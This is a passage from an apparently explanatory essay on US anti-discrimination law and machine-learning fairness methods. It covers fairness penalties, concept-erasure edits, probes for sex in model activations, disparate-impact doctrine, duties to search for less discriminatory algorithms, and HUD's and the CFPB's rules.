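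Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley challenged this assumption in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017). They consider a decision rule f(x, z) that uses both the permitted information x and the attribute z. If x fully reveals z, then z = g(x) for some formula g. A model can then compute f(x, g(x)), which gives the same decisions without receiving z. They argue that the law should be no less suspicious of this rule than of one that uses z openly.

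Permitted information usually reveals sex only in part, so training a model towards equal hiring rates can hurt some women and help some men. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates and based past hiring decisions on experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women had longer hair. When the researchers trained a model towards equal hiring rates, it began to favour long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience whom the old rule would have hired, and it favoured some long-haired men with less experience. The researchers found the same pattern in real applications to a master's programme after adding artificial bias against women. The training turned 43 acceptances into rejections, including those of five women whose other details resembled men's.

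Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, proved a more general result for two groups. They considered every way of predicting a number, such as a salary, that does not receive the attribute and gives both groups the same spread of predictions. Under mild assumptions, the most accurate of these methods depends on only two quantities. One is the best ordinary prediction from x. The other is proportional to

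P(group 1 | x) / p₁ − P(group 2 | x) / p₂

where P(group 1 | x) is the probability that a person with information x belongs to group 1, and p₁ is that group's share of the population. Suppose half of all applicants are women and one résumé suggests an 80% chance that its author is a woman. With women as group 1, the expression equals 0.8/0.5 − 0.2/0.5 = 1.2. For a résumé that gives no clue it equals 0. The best equal-outcome predictor therefore estimates each applicant's sex and uses the estimate.

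Lohaus and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way. They trained image classifiers on photographs of celebrities to recognise one attribute, such as smiling. A penalty during training pushed each network to answer "yes" equally often for two groups defined by a second, protected attribute, such as sex. They trained networks at 12 penalty strengths for each of the 72 pairs formed from nine attributes. They then trained a linear probe to predict the protected attribute from each network's last layer.

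In 71 of the 72 experiments, the probe tended to become more accurate as the penalty grew, and in 62 the trend was statistically significant. When the networks were trained to predict whether a face was labelled "attractive", the probe's accuracy at predicting sex rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%. Networks trained on a second set of photographs, labelled by race, mostly showed the same trend.

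The researchers next built a network that uses sex openly. It has two outputs, or heads, which both read the last layer. One, f(x), scores the face for the task, and the other, g(x), estimates the person's sex. The final score is

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

and the answer is "yes" when F(x) is above zero. The number a₁ sets how many points a person gains or loses for their estimated sex, while a₂ moves everybody's score by the same amount. Because both heads are simple weighted sums of the same activations, engineers can merge them into one, and the finished network then has the same structure as any other.

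On the attractiveness task, this openly sex-based network's decisions matched those of the penalised networks about as closely as two penalised networks trained from different random starting points matched each other. The researchers then replaced each person's g(x) with the typical value for the other sex. For the networks with the most equal rates, up to 30% of people received a different answer, compared with about 7% when the researchers only retrained a network. Some people the network had rejected would have received a "yes" if they had looked like the other sex. Lohaus and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can amount to disparate treatment and is probably unlawful in many US settings.

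Their evidence is good but indirect, because they swapped sex in the two-headed copy rather than in the penalised network itself. They also concede that they cannot show that sex decided any one person's answer, because retraining changes some answers too. On the smiling task, where the penalty had narrowed the gap between the sexes only from 15 points to 10, few answers changed and the test was inconclusive. Photographs also usually show a person's sex more clearly than résumés do.

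An employer could also dispute the legal argument's assumption that two people with the same f(x) are similarly situated. If f learned from managers who underrated women, a woman with the same score as a man is probably the better candidate, and raising her score corrects an error. Lohaus and colleagues accept this defence but expect it to succeed only in very narrow circumstances.

### Whether erasing the attribute does the same

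Lohaus and colleagues did not test methods that erase the attribute, and they did not expect their result to hold for those methods. But they thought it was worth asking whether the earlier layers of a network that uses one might still separate the groups.

Other experiments show that the strength of a signal is, by itself, a poor guide to how a model treats people. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), chest X-ray models that encoded patients' demographic attributes more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. In the celebrity experiments, by contrast, a strong signal accompanied more equal results. The two studies used different measures of fairness, and the X-ray models had no penalty for unequal results.

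Language models have produced results closer to the celebrity one. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that the harder they pushed models to stop relying on misleading patterns in a dataset, the more strongly the models encoded those patterns. None of those patterns concerned race or sex. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, used probes to expose cases in which training had reduced the gender bias in a model's output only superficially.

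None of these studies applies the two-headed test to a model after affine editing, but some algebra gives part of the answer. Suppose a model scores an applicant by multiplying each activation in v by a weight in w and adding up the results, which gives ⟨w, v⟩. After the edit, the score is

⟨w, v′⟩ = ⟨w, v⟩ − ⟨w, u⟩⟨v, u⟩ + b⟨w, u⟩

This has the same form as F(x). Here f(x) is the original score, g(x) is the applicant's position along the direction for sex, ⟨v, u⟩, a₁ is −⟨w, u⟩, and a₂ is b⟨w, u⟩. A plaintiff's expert could therefore truthfully testify that the edit adds or subtracts points according to an estimate of the applicant's sex.

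The company's expert would reply that the size of a₁ matters. Affine editing sets it to exactly cancel the weight the model already gave to that direction. In the two-applicant example, the original score was half the first activation plus the second. The edited score is the second activation plus 1, so the first no longer affects it. Replacing a man's estimated sex with a woman's would leave this score unchanged.

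In a model trained for equal selection rates, a₁ takes whatever value makes the rates equal. If men in the applicant pool have more experience, cancelling the model's use of sex does not equalize the rates, so a₁ has to go further, and the final score then depends on estimated sex. This is the clearest legal difference between the two approaches. It is exact only for a single edit followed by a weighted sum. A language model has many more steps, some of which may use other traces of sex, so the company would have to run the swap on its own model to show the same thing.

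### Two descriptions of one edit

The rejected man has a good reply based on the same example. Suppose every man's first activation is 2.8 and every woman's is 1.2, and the company interviews anyone who scores above 1.2 after the edit. The company would make the same decisions if it left the original scores alone and required more than 1.6 from men and more than 0.8 from women. The 1991 amendment forbids using different cutoff scores for men and women.

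He could add that this can be discrimination even if nobody recorded his sex. Lohaus and colleagues argue that it is legally irrelevant whether a system receives a protected attribute or infers it. Otherwise an employer could escape liability by sorting people by their appearance. The edit also depends on how a résumé reads, so a woman whose first activation was 2.8 would lose 0.4 points too, like the short-haired women in the hiring example.

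The company can answer that it is equally accurate to describe its edited model as one that ignores the first activation. Kim discusses an employer that finds its supervisors consistently rated Black employees lower than equally productive colleagues, so it removes the ratings from its training data. White applicants lose an advantage, but in her view they were never entitled to a model that favoured them unfairly. The company would say it removed one direction from the activations for the same reason.

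The two descriptions use different baselines. The rejected man compares his edited score with his original one, while the company compares it with the score he would have received if sex had never counted. Kim argues that no single correct model exists before a developer considers fairness, so an applicant isn't entitled to the earlier model's scores. This argument is persuasive where a paired test has shown that the original model gave women lower scores because of their sex. It also applies when the bias is in the opposite direction. In Karvonen and Marks's test of Mistral, the edit closed the gap mainly by lowering the interview rate for Black names, so the likely plaintiffs would be Black applicants who lost an advantage.

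The company's case is weaker if the direction also reflects qualifications. If engineers fit the edit to past applicants' résumés, the direction between the men's and women's averages might partly reflect experience. The edit would then lower experienced men's scores for something other than their sex. Fitting the edit to matched texts that differ only in signals of sex reduces this risk. If the texts are invented, like those Karvonen and Marks used, the company also doesn't need to record any real applicant's race or sex to fit the edit.

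Separate cutoffs are harder to defend, though they have technical advantages. Lipton and colleagues proved that, for a given limit on the gap in selection rates, the most accurate rule applies a different cutoff to each group. This rule also keeps the order of candidates within each group, so no one moves ahead of others of the same sex for having long hair. On the master's applications, separate cutoffs brought men's and women's admission rates almost level and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. But if the original scores did not depend on sex, separate cutoffs would make the decisions depend on it. The 1991 ban rules out this most accurate way to equalize selection rates, at least for employment tests.

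### Changes made before anybody applies

Scholars also disagree about whether using race only while designing a model reduces a developer's legal risk. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish between the algorithm that learns from past data and the screening rule it produces, which scores applicants. Lohaus and colleagues describe an argument by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and others that building nondiscrimination into the initial design is safest and that changing finished scores by race is riskier. They contrast this with the view of Jason Bent, who asked in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) whether an employer may use race to counteract a disparity that a race-blind algorithm would produce. Bent argued that combining racial data with any fairness constraint expresses an intention to treat races differently, even if the developer uses the data only in training. He then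 defended such models as affirmative action.

Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, also expect courts to see many fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action". They cite university admissions cases that bar fixed numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, compares race-based adjustments inside an algorithm to a point system. Affine editing could be compared to a point system too, because it multiplies an estimate of race by a fixed number, a₁.

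Kim thinks these scholars skip a step, because a court should first ask whether a use of race is discrimination at all. Employers may lawfully recruit more widely to attract minority applicants, for example, as long as they don't choose among applicants by race. She sees no legal problem in collecting more data about an under-represented group or in changing what a model predicts. For example, one health-care program gave extra help to patients with high predicted costs, and it overlooked sick Black patients because the health system spent less on them. Predicting illness instead greatly reduced the disparity. At the other extreme, she thinks changing people's scores by race to produce proportional outcomes is probably unlawful.

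She leaves a grey area between these for models that take race into account when they score a new applicant. Affine editing falls in this area because its designers fix the formula in advance, but the formula acts on each applicant's inferred race.

The company's engineers could try to avoid the grey area by building the edit into the model's stored weights, much as Lohaus and colleagues merged their model's two heads. In the two-applicant example, they would replace the scoring rule with "the second activation plus 1". No step in the program would then measure an applicant's sex, but every decision would stay the same. A court that cared only about when the adjustment happens would have to treat two identical sets of decisions differently. It makes more sense to ask whether the finished rule depends on sex, and whether the company changed the rule after people had relied on it.

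The company could defend the edit as voluntary affirmative action. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed voluntary affirmative action plans under Title VII if they served the statute's purpose of opening up jobs, avoided unnecessary harm to other workers, and did not aim at a permanent racial or sexual balance. This defence would be awkward because the company would have to argue that its edit gives a permissible preference, after telling the first court that the edit gives no preference at all.

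Deleting race can also prevent a model from correcting other people's bias. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. An algorithm can learn that those students earn better college grades than their letters suggest, and adjust its predictions, only if it knows students' race. An employer that erased race could more easily defend itself against a charge of using it, but would have to leave such errors in place or stop using the letters.

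European employers face a similar debate over "positive action", the EU term for affirmative action. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) argues that correcting biased measurements, or a model that is less accurate for one group, need not count as positive action, because the uncorrected model was never neutral. Lohaus and colleagues note that EU law gives employers more freedom than US law does to correct the European equivalent of disparate impact.

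## What removal would prove in a disparate-impact case

The applicant the logistics company rejected can also sue without claiming that anyone meant to exclude women. Her disparate-impact claim would depend on how many women the model rejects and whether the company has a good enough reason for it.

The doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had openly kept Black employees in its lowest-paid department. By 1965 it had replaced that policy with requirements for a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of the state's White men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. Employees hired before the requirements did the same jobs well without a diploma. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against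 the company. It held that Congress had directed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

Deleting a model's signal for sex is evidence about what the model uses and what the company intended, so it doesn't answer a disparate-impact claim, which is about consequences. It can still matter at each of the three steps courts follow. The plaintiff first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, which is a heavier burden than in a disparate-treatment case, where the employer only has to state a reason. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

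### A disparity caused by an identified practice

Title VII requires the plaintiff to identify each practice she challenges, so showing that a company employs few women isn't enough. She may treat the whole decision process as one practice if she shows that its parts can't be separated for analysis.

The Supreme Court stressed the same point about housing in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas nonprofit alleged that the state awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black city neighbourhoods and too few in White suburbs. The Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but only where the plaintiff can point to a policy of the defendant that causes the disparity. The trial court then ruled against the nonprofit because it had not identified such a policy.

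An employer also can't defend one unequal stage by balancing the numbers later. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for supervisor to pass a written exam. About 54% of the Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of the White candidates. The agency then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of the White ones, and argued that this result defeated the discrimination claim. The Supreme Court disagreed, 5–4, because Title VII protects each individual and the exam had shut some Black candidates out. If the logistics company's recruiters made up for the model's disparity by hiring more of the women it recommended, the women the model had rejected could still sue.

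It is less clear how large a disparity has to be. The best-known measure is the four-fifths guideline, which federal agencies published in 1978 in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths, or 80%, of the rate for the most successful group. This is a rule of thumb, so a smaller difference can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are too small to rule out chance. Stanford AI Lab quotes court rulings that there is no rigid mathematical threshold. The EEOC now wants to withdraw the guidelines, but a plaintiff could still present the same figures to a court.

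### A model that ignores sex and still fails the guideline

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for warehouse jobs. Career gaps appear in 20% of the men's applications and 40% of the women's. The model rejects everyone with a gap. Of the rest, it accepts those with warehouse experience, who make up half of the remaining men and half of the remaining women.

| | Applicants | No career gap | Interviewed | Selection rate |
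|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 80 | 40 | 40% |
| Women | 100 | 60 | 30 | 30% |

The women's rate is 0.75 of the men's, below four-fifths. With only 200 applicants, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 14% of the time, so a court might want more data. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same rates, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

Swapping an applicant's name and pronouns never changes a decision, because the model uses only employment gaps and experience. There is therefore no use of sex to remove. If the engineers fit a direction for sex to texts that differ only in names and pronouns, and then neutralise it, the same 70 people will get interviews. The company could truthfully report that sex has no effect on its decisions, and the ratio would still be 0.75.

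In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court warned against holding defendants liable for disparities they did not create, and the company might argue that it didn't create the career gaps. But Duke Power hadn't created the state's segregated schools either. It lost because it chose to require a diploma, and the logistics company similarly uses a model that rejects people with gaps.

Internal evidence can help the applicant identify that practice. Nobody told the model to reject people with gaps, and it outputs only "interview" or "reject". Her expert could look for a direction that represents career gaps, remove it and run all 200 applications again. If the model then accepted half of each group, and removing random directions didn't have the same effect, the expert would have good evidence that the treatment of gaps caused the whole disparity. Filling in the missing dates on the résumés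 would be a simpler test, but the expert would first have to suspect that gaps mattered.

The company can use the same technique. Under Title VII, if an employer shows that a practice does not cause the disparity, it does not have to prove that the practice is a business necessity. The technical report shows that the model's use of sex does not cause the disparity, but the applicant is challenging the rejection of people with gaps.

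Internal evidence could support a claim even when the model selects men and women at equal overall rates. Suppose the model also favoured customer-service experience, which more women had, and this exactly offset the effect of the gaps. A woman rejected for a gap could compare the rule to the exam in *Teal*. The company would reply that its model is one practice, not a series of hurdles, because it weighs everything together. Her argument would be stronger if the expert showed that no other qualification could make up for a gap, because the rule would then work like a pass mark.

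### What complete removal would guarantee

Removing information about sex guarantees equal selection rates, unlike removing only the model's use of that information. Let Z be the final activations from which the model computes its decision, S the applicant's sex, and D the decision, with D = 1 for an interview. The model may also use a random draw that is unrelated to sex and to Z.

Because the decision depends only on Z, everyone with the same activations z has the same chance of an interview, h(z). The selection rate for a group s is the average of these chances over the activations that occur in the group:

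P(D = 1 | S = s) = sum over z of h(z) × P(Z = z | S = s)

If Z is independent of S, each pattern of activations is equally common among men and women, so P(Z = z | S = s) = P(Z = z). The formula becomes

P(D = 1 | S = s) = sum over z of h(z) × P(Z = z)

The right-hand side no longer contains s, so the rate is the same for both groups. Therefore, if a model decides from Z alone and selects men and women in the population at different rates, Z must still contain information about sex.

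The interview list also shows how much information about sex must remain in the final activations. In the career-gap example, someone who guessed "man" for everyone the model accepted and "woman" for everyone it rejected would be right about 40 of the 100 men and 70 of the 100 women, or 55% overall. If the company reports that its probes of the final activations did no better than 50%, the probes missed some of that information.

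The calculation also works in reverse. With equal numbers of men and women, if the best possible probe identifies sex correctly with probability a, no decision computed from Z can produce a gap in selection rates larger than 2a − 1. A best possible accuracy of 51% therefore limits the gap to 2 percentage points. But an employer that selects very few applicants can still fail the four-fifths guideline, even when sex is almost undetectable in its model's activations. If it interviews 5% of men and 3% of women, the gap is 2 points and the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.6.

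Equal selection rates do not prove that information about sex has been removed from the model, because a company could equalise the rates by setting different cutoffs for men and women.

### Why existing edits fall short of the guarantee

LEACE makes men's and women's average scores equal under a linear scoring rule, but it can leave their selection rates unequal. The gap can depend on where the company sets its cutoff. Suppose both groups average 50 points on a bell-shaped curve, with a standard deviation of 12 for men and 8 for women. A cutoff of 62 passes about 16% of men and 7% of women, a ratio of roughly 0.42. A cutoff of 50 passes half of each group, and a cutoff of 38 passes a larger share of women than men. The company could therefore fail the guideline by raising its cutoff, even if the edit stayed the same.

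Nonlinear methods such as Obliviator and MANCE come closer to independence, but the proof requires independence in everything the decision depends on, including the model's later layers and any recruiter's choices.

Independence also depends on the population, so it can disappear when the applicants change. Suppose the company tests the model on recent school-leavers, among whom 20% of both sexes have a gap. If the final activations record only gaps and warehouse experience, they are independent of sex in this group, and the model accepts 40% of both men and women. The company then advertises to parents returning to work, and gaps become twice as common among women as among men. The same model now accepts 40% of men and 30% of women. Stanford AI Lab similarly warns that one policy can have a significant disparate impact in one place and none in another.

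Complete removal may also reduce accuracy. Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women could do the job well. A perfect model would accept exactly those people, at rates of 50% and 40%. Any model with equal rates must make at least 10 mistakes, for example by rejecting 10 qualified men or accepting 10 unqualified women.

This limit rarely matters for a model that already makes many mistakes. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, measure a model's usefulness, U, as the share of qualified people it accepts minus a weight times the share of unqualified people it accepts. With a weight of 1, they prove that an equally useful rule with equal selection rates exists whenever U is no higher than

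U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, n₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of men and women, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the qualified shares of men and women, where BR₁ is the larger. In the example, U* is 1 − (100/110) × 0.1, or about 0.91. A model that accepts 70% of qualified applicants and 30% of unqualified ones has a U of only 0.4.

The theorem shows that such a rule exists, but its proof relies on knowing who is qualified. A developer has only the résumés and may be unable to build the rule. An employer that erases everything related to sex from its model's activations may therefore lose more accuracy than the theorem suggests.

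### Business necessity

At the second step, the company has to justify rejecting people with career gaps. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court held that a hiring requirement must be demonstrably related to job performance, and that good intentions do not excuse a requirement that isn't. The company would usually need a validation study, which might compare the model's scores with how well workers later did the job. Under housing rules, a landlord must instead show that a practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest. The credit rule, before the CFPB removed it, required a legitimate business need.

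Internal evidence can support such a defence by showing what the model relies on. If the company says that career gaps matter because people forget how to use its scanning equipment, its expert might show that the model lowers a score only when an applicant has not used similar equipment recently. The applicant's expert could undermine that explanation by showing that the model has a single direction for career gaps and treats a year of parental leave followed by a recent warehouse job like a year away just before applying.

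Neither finding replaces a validation study. If engineers find a direction they label "reliability" and show that it raises applicants' scores, they still haven't proved that high scorers turn up for work more often. The company needs workers' performance records for that. If an internal edit changes whom the model selects, the company also needs to check that its earlier study still applies. Karvonen and Marks's edit made Gemma-3 12B recommend many more applicants, so a study of the original model's choices would be weak evidence about the edited model's.

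An employer's own conduct can undermine its justification too. Stanford AI Lab describes a challenge to Alabama's rule that people take the driving-licence exam in English. The state argued that the rule made roads safer, but it accepted licences from non-English speakers who had qualified elsewhere, and it had previously offered the exam in 14 languages. The lower courts rejected the justification, although the Supreme Court later ended the case because private individuals could not bring such a claim. The logistics company would have a similar problem if it rejected applicants with gaps while hiring temporary staff with gaps through an agency.

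### An edited model as the less discriminatory alternative

Even if the company justifies its practice, the applicant can offer a less discriminatory alternative, which could be an edited version of the company's own model. Suppose her expert neutralises the direction for career gaps and raises the cutoff so that the model still selects 70 people, now 35 men and 35 women. If these 70 would do the job as well as the original 70, the company could have avoided the disparity.

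Deleting the model's signal for sex would not count as a less discriminatory alternative in this example, because it changes no decisions. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) cites rulings that an alternative must actually reduce the disparity, and that a speculative one is not enough. The deletion would help only if the original model used the signal against women. In that case, the company's own comparison of the model before and after the edit could prove that the earlier disparity was avoidable.

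The law is unclear about how well the alternative has to perform. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required an alternative to be equally effective and took its cost into account. Congress rejected that decision in 1991 but, instead of writing a new standard, told courts to apply the law as it stood the day before the ruling, which was also unclear. Some courts still require equal effectiveness, while others accept comparable effectiveness. Black and colleagues think the second reading is better and note that courts have expected employers to bear some extra administrative costs.

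Karvonen and Marks's general-knowledge scores would not settle this question, because an employer cares about how well the people it selects do the job. The employer may have no job-performance data for the people its model used to reject. Laufer and colleagues explain that companies usually learn outcomes only for people they selected. The logistics company has never seen how applicants with career gaps perform. It could find out by hiring some for a trial period before a dispute arises.

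A plaintiff could also make an alternative look better than it is. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that memorises the company's past data and classifies everyone in it perfectly, then accepts an equal share of each group among the applicants in the lawsuit. The rule would look accurate and show no disparity, but it would be useless for the next applicant. They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that people can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate in future, with a significantly smaller disparity. They think courts should be more suspicious of a complicated alternative to a simple model, because the complicated one is more likely to have memorised its data.

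A small internal edit does well on this test because it leaves most of the original model unchanged. But if an expert tries 500 edits and presents the one that works best on the disputed applications, that edit may work there only by chance. The expert should choose the edit using one set of applications and test it on another.

### The case for a duty to search

The applicant may not have the money, data or model access needed to find an alternative. Black and colleagues argue that the company should have to search for less discriminatory algorithms before it uses a model with a disparate impact. As part of proving business necessity, it would have to show that its search was reasonable.

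Black and colleagues start from model multiplicity, which means that many different models can be equally accurate at a task. If a model classifies nine out of ten people correctly, the one mistake could affect any of the ten. With thousands of applicants, equally accurate models can differ widely in how often they select men and women. Developers who compare models only for accuracy are unlikely to pick the one with the smallest disparity. Black and colleagues conclude that a less discriminatory model almost always exists, and that a company can hardly call its model "necessary" if a modest search would have found an equally good, less discriminatory one.

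Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search of this kind on census data, using models that predict people's incomes. They retrained a model up to 100 times on random samples of the data and kept the version with the smallest disparity on a separate set of people. As the number of versions grew, the chosen version's disparity on new data fell on average, with no loss of usefulness. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one dataset and a kind of model that takes little computing power to retrain. An employer that buys a large language model can't retrain it 100 times. It could more easily compare several internal edits, instructions and cutoffs, and a company that already edits its model to remove information about sex would struggle to argue that such a search was too difficult.

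Black and colleagues ask companies only for a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model, with the effort depending on the cost of the search, industry practice and the size of the disparity. The company would record what it tried and why it stopped. This would address the objection employers may raise that the duty forces them to prove a negative, because nobody can examine every possible model. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any less discriminatory model exists is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known. But they also show that, given full information about the population, a company can efficiently get very close to the smallest possible disparity.

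The legal objection is harder to answer, because the 1991 amendment expressly lets the plaintiff prove an alternative at the third step. Black and colleagues reply that courts have sometimes also considered alternatives at the second step. In *Bradley v. Pizzaco of Nebraska* (1993), a pizza company banned beards, which excluded many Black men with a skin condition that makes shaving painful. The company lost partly because it had not shown that a ban with a medical exception would fail to meet its needs. The *Uniform Guidelines* also tell employers to look for suitable alternatives when they validate a test. But Black and colleagues concede that no court had yet considered a duty to search for alternative algorithms. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the guidelines makes a federal duty less likely, because it emphasises the plaintiff's burden of proof and rejects the guidance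 on validation studies, according to The National Law Review.

Other critics think it unfair to punish an employer for missing a model it did not know about. Black and colleagues discuss a 2019 article's proposal to hold an employer liable only if it had considered a less discriminatory algorithm and rejected it. That rule would reward companies for not looking for alternatives. If companies had a duty to search, ignorance would protect only those that had made a reasonable effort. The logistics company would then be in a difficult position if its engineers had tested an edit for career gaps, found that the model worked as well with it, and left it off. Their records would show that an alternative existed and that the company had rejected it.

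The duty could also become a formality. A company might define performance so narrowly that no alternative ever qualifies, or refuse any loss of accuracy. Black and colleagues would require the company to justify both its measure of performance and the difference it treats as meaningful. They also argue that searching for alternatives should not excuse a model that is too inaccurate to use or that learned from discriminatory records. Their example is tenant screening, which relies on criminal records, eviction records and credit scores that earlier discrimination has shaped. If the logistics company's model learned from the ratings of managers who routinely marked down returning mothers, even the least discriminatory version might predict those biased ratings.

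## What regulators have accepted as proof

A regulator may question the logistics company's model before any applicant sues, and it can decide in advance what evidence it will accept. The closest precedent for a technical defence comes from housing. In August 2019, the federal housing department proposed letting landlords and lenders defeat a disparate-impact claim by proving that their models did not rely on stand-ins for race, sex or other protected attributes (HUD, 2019).

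### The defence HUD proposed in 2019

The defence applied when a plaintiff blamed a disparity on a model, such as one that scores prospective tenants. The defendant had to list the material factors among the model's inputs and show that none relied in any material part on "substitutes or close proxies for protected classes". It also had to show that the model predicted credit risk or a similar valid objective. Proving both was a complete defence, and the defendant could raise it at the start of the case, before the plaintiff had obtained any internal documents.

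A defendant had two other ways to win. It could show that it was using the model as intended and that the model came from a recognised third party that sets industry standards. Or it could show that a neutral expert had tested the model, judged it statistically sound and found no close proxies among its factors. The logistics company might want to commission a similar certificate for its edited model.

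HUD was responding to requests for a safe harbour for complicated models. It thought such models could help extend credit to underserved communities. HUD relied on *Inclusive Communities*, in which the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity. It reasoned that a defendant could examine its model factor by factor and show that none of them caused the disparity. HUD denied that this gave models a special exemption, because a plaintiff could reply by showing that a factor was correlated with a protected class.

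HUD did not specify how strong the correlation had to be to defeat the defence. Suppose a landlord's model rejects anyone with a career gap, and 20% of men and 40% of women have one. The correlation between gaps and sex is about 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means gaps predict sex perfectly. If 0.22 is enough, hardly any model could qualify for the defence. If it isn't, the landlord wins even though the model rejects women for gaps at twice the rate of men.

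In *Comments to the Department of Housing and Urban Development on Disparate Impact*, Rieke, Koepke and Janardan (2019) objected on behalf of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and justice, that "close proxy" has no agreed statistical definition. They said judges would therefore have to settle disputes on which experts disagreed.

Rieke and colleagues mainly objected that a model can produce large disparities without any close proxy among its inputs. A Federal Reserve study had found that the length of a person's credit history partly stood in for age, although credit files contained no obvious substitute for a protected attribute. Bias can also enter when developers choose what to predict, collect training data or label it. Rieke and colleagues gave the example of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. It does not receive race as an input,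 but it wrongly labelled Black people as high-risk disproportionately often. They thought the cause might be an interaction between several inputs and biases in the data, rather than any single input. An investigator would therefore need the model's design documents, training data, code and test results as well as a list of its inputs.

HUD dropped the algorithm defences from its final rule in September 2020. It expected the law on algorithms and machine learning to keep developing, and thought it premature to address them directly. But it added a defence for practices that predict an outcome. EPIC (2020), a privacy organisation that had opposed the original proposal, complained that HUD had simply replaced the word "algorithm" with "predictive analysis". EPIC also quoted a housing group's criticism that the new exemption seemed to confuse disparate impact with intentional discrimination.

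A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the 2020 rule before it took effect, so no defendant ever benefited from it. The court found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that HUD had acted arbitrarily (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2021). HUD then restored its 2013 rule, which uses the usual three-step test for disparate impact (HUD, 2023).

### Whether internal evidence would have been better

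Evidence from inside a model would have answered part of Upturn's objection. In the earlier résumé example, fifteen cues each have a correlation of only 0.3 with sex, but together they identify it about 89% of the time. An expert who examined the inputs one at a time might approve all fifteen, and a defendant under HUD's proposed rule would have had no reason to look for the combined signal. A probe could detect that signal in the model's activations, and an edit might neutralise it.

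But a defence based on the model's internals would repeat HUD's larger mistake. HUD treated the absence of a stand-in for a protected trait as proof that the model did not cause the disparity. Like the warehouse model, the landlord's model can cause a disparity by rejecting people with career gaps, even if it doesn't use sex.

A regulator would also have to decide how accurate a probe can be before the model fails, which raises the problem of defining a "close proxy" again. It could at least base that limit on outcomes. If it would tolerate a gap of 5 percentage points in selection rates, it could require that no probe identify sex with more than 52.5% accuracy, assuming equal numbers of men and women. That limit follows from the earlier formula, 2a − 1, which holds only for the best possible probe. Counting the model's decisions for men and women would be easier and more reliable.

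### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Since 2025, federal agencies have tried to eliminate disparate-impact claims rather than give companies a special defence against them, as HUD proposed in 2019. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but it can direct agencies to change their regulations and enforcement priorities.

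In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Supreme Court had already held, in the case about Alabama's driving exam, that private individuals could not bring impact claims under Title VI, so the change ended a form of enforcement that only the government could still use. In January 2026, HUD proposed rescinding the regulations it had restored in 2023.

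These measures reduce how often a federal agency will ask a company to justify a disparity, but none of them makes a technical report a defence.

### The 2026 credit rule

The CFPB's change to Regulation B, in force since July, is the most detailed of these measures. The old official commentary explained the disparate-impact test to lenders.

The CFPB replaced this with a comment headed "Disparate treatment". Neutral criteria are now unlawful only if they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on protected characteristics. The CFPB also deleted a warning that plaintiffs could challenge neutral factors in credit-scoring systems because of their effects.

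Credit law gives one kind of statistical evidence a formal role. A lender may use an applicant's age in a scoring system if the system is "demonstrably and statistically sound". Rieke and colleagues contrasted this with HUD's proposal. A lender that meets the standard may consider age but isn't immune from claims about the system's effects. The 2026 rule left that permission in place.

Many commenters on the draft rule argued that impact liability was especially important for AI models because intent is hard to prove. The CFPB replied that a neutral policy can still break the law if it is a proxy or pretext for discrimination. It added that impact liability might burden AI developers and so hold back models that could expand access to credit. It ultimately considered the matter already decided by Congress.

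The rule is vaguer about lenders' own checks. Outside mortgages, lenders often don't know their customers' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. Industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep doing this to look for disparities. The CFPB declined, because it thought the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and it had no authority over the other laws involved. It also left it to the courts to decide whether a statistical imbalance alone can support a disparate-treatment claim.

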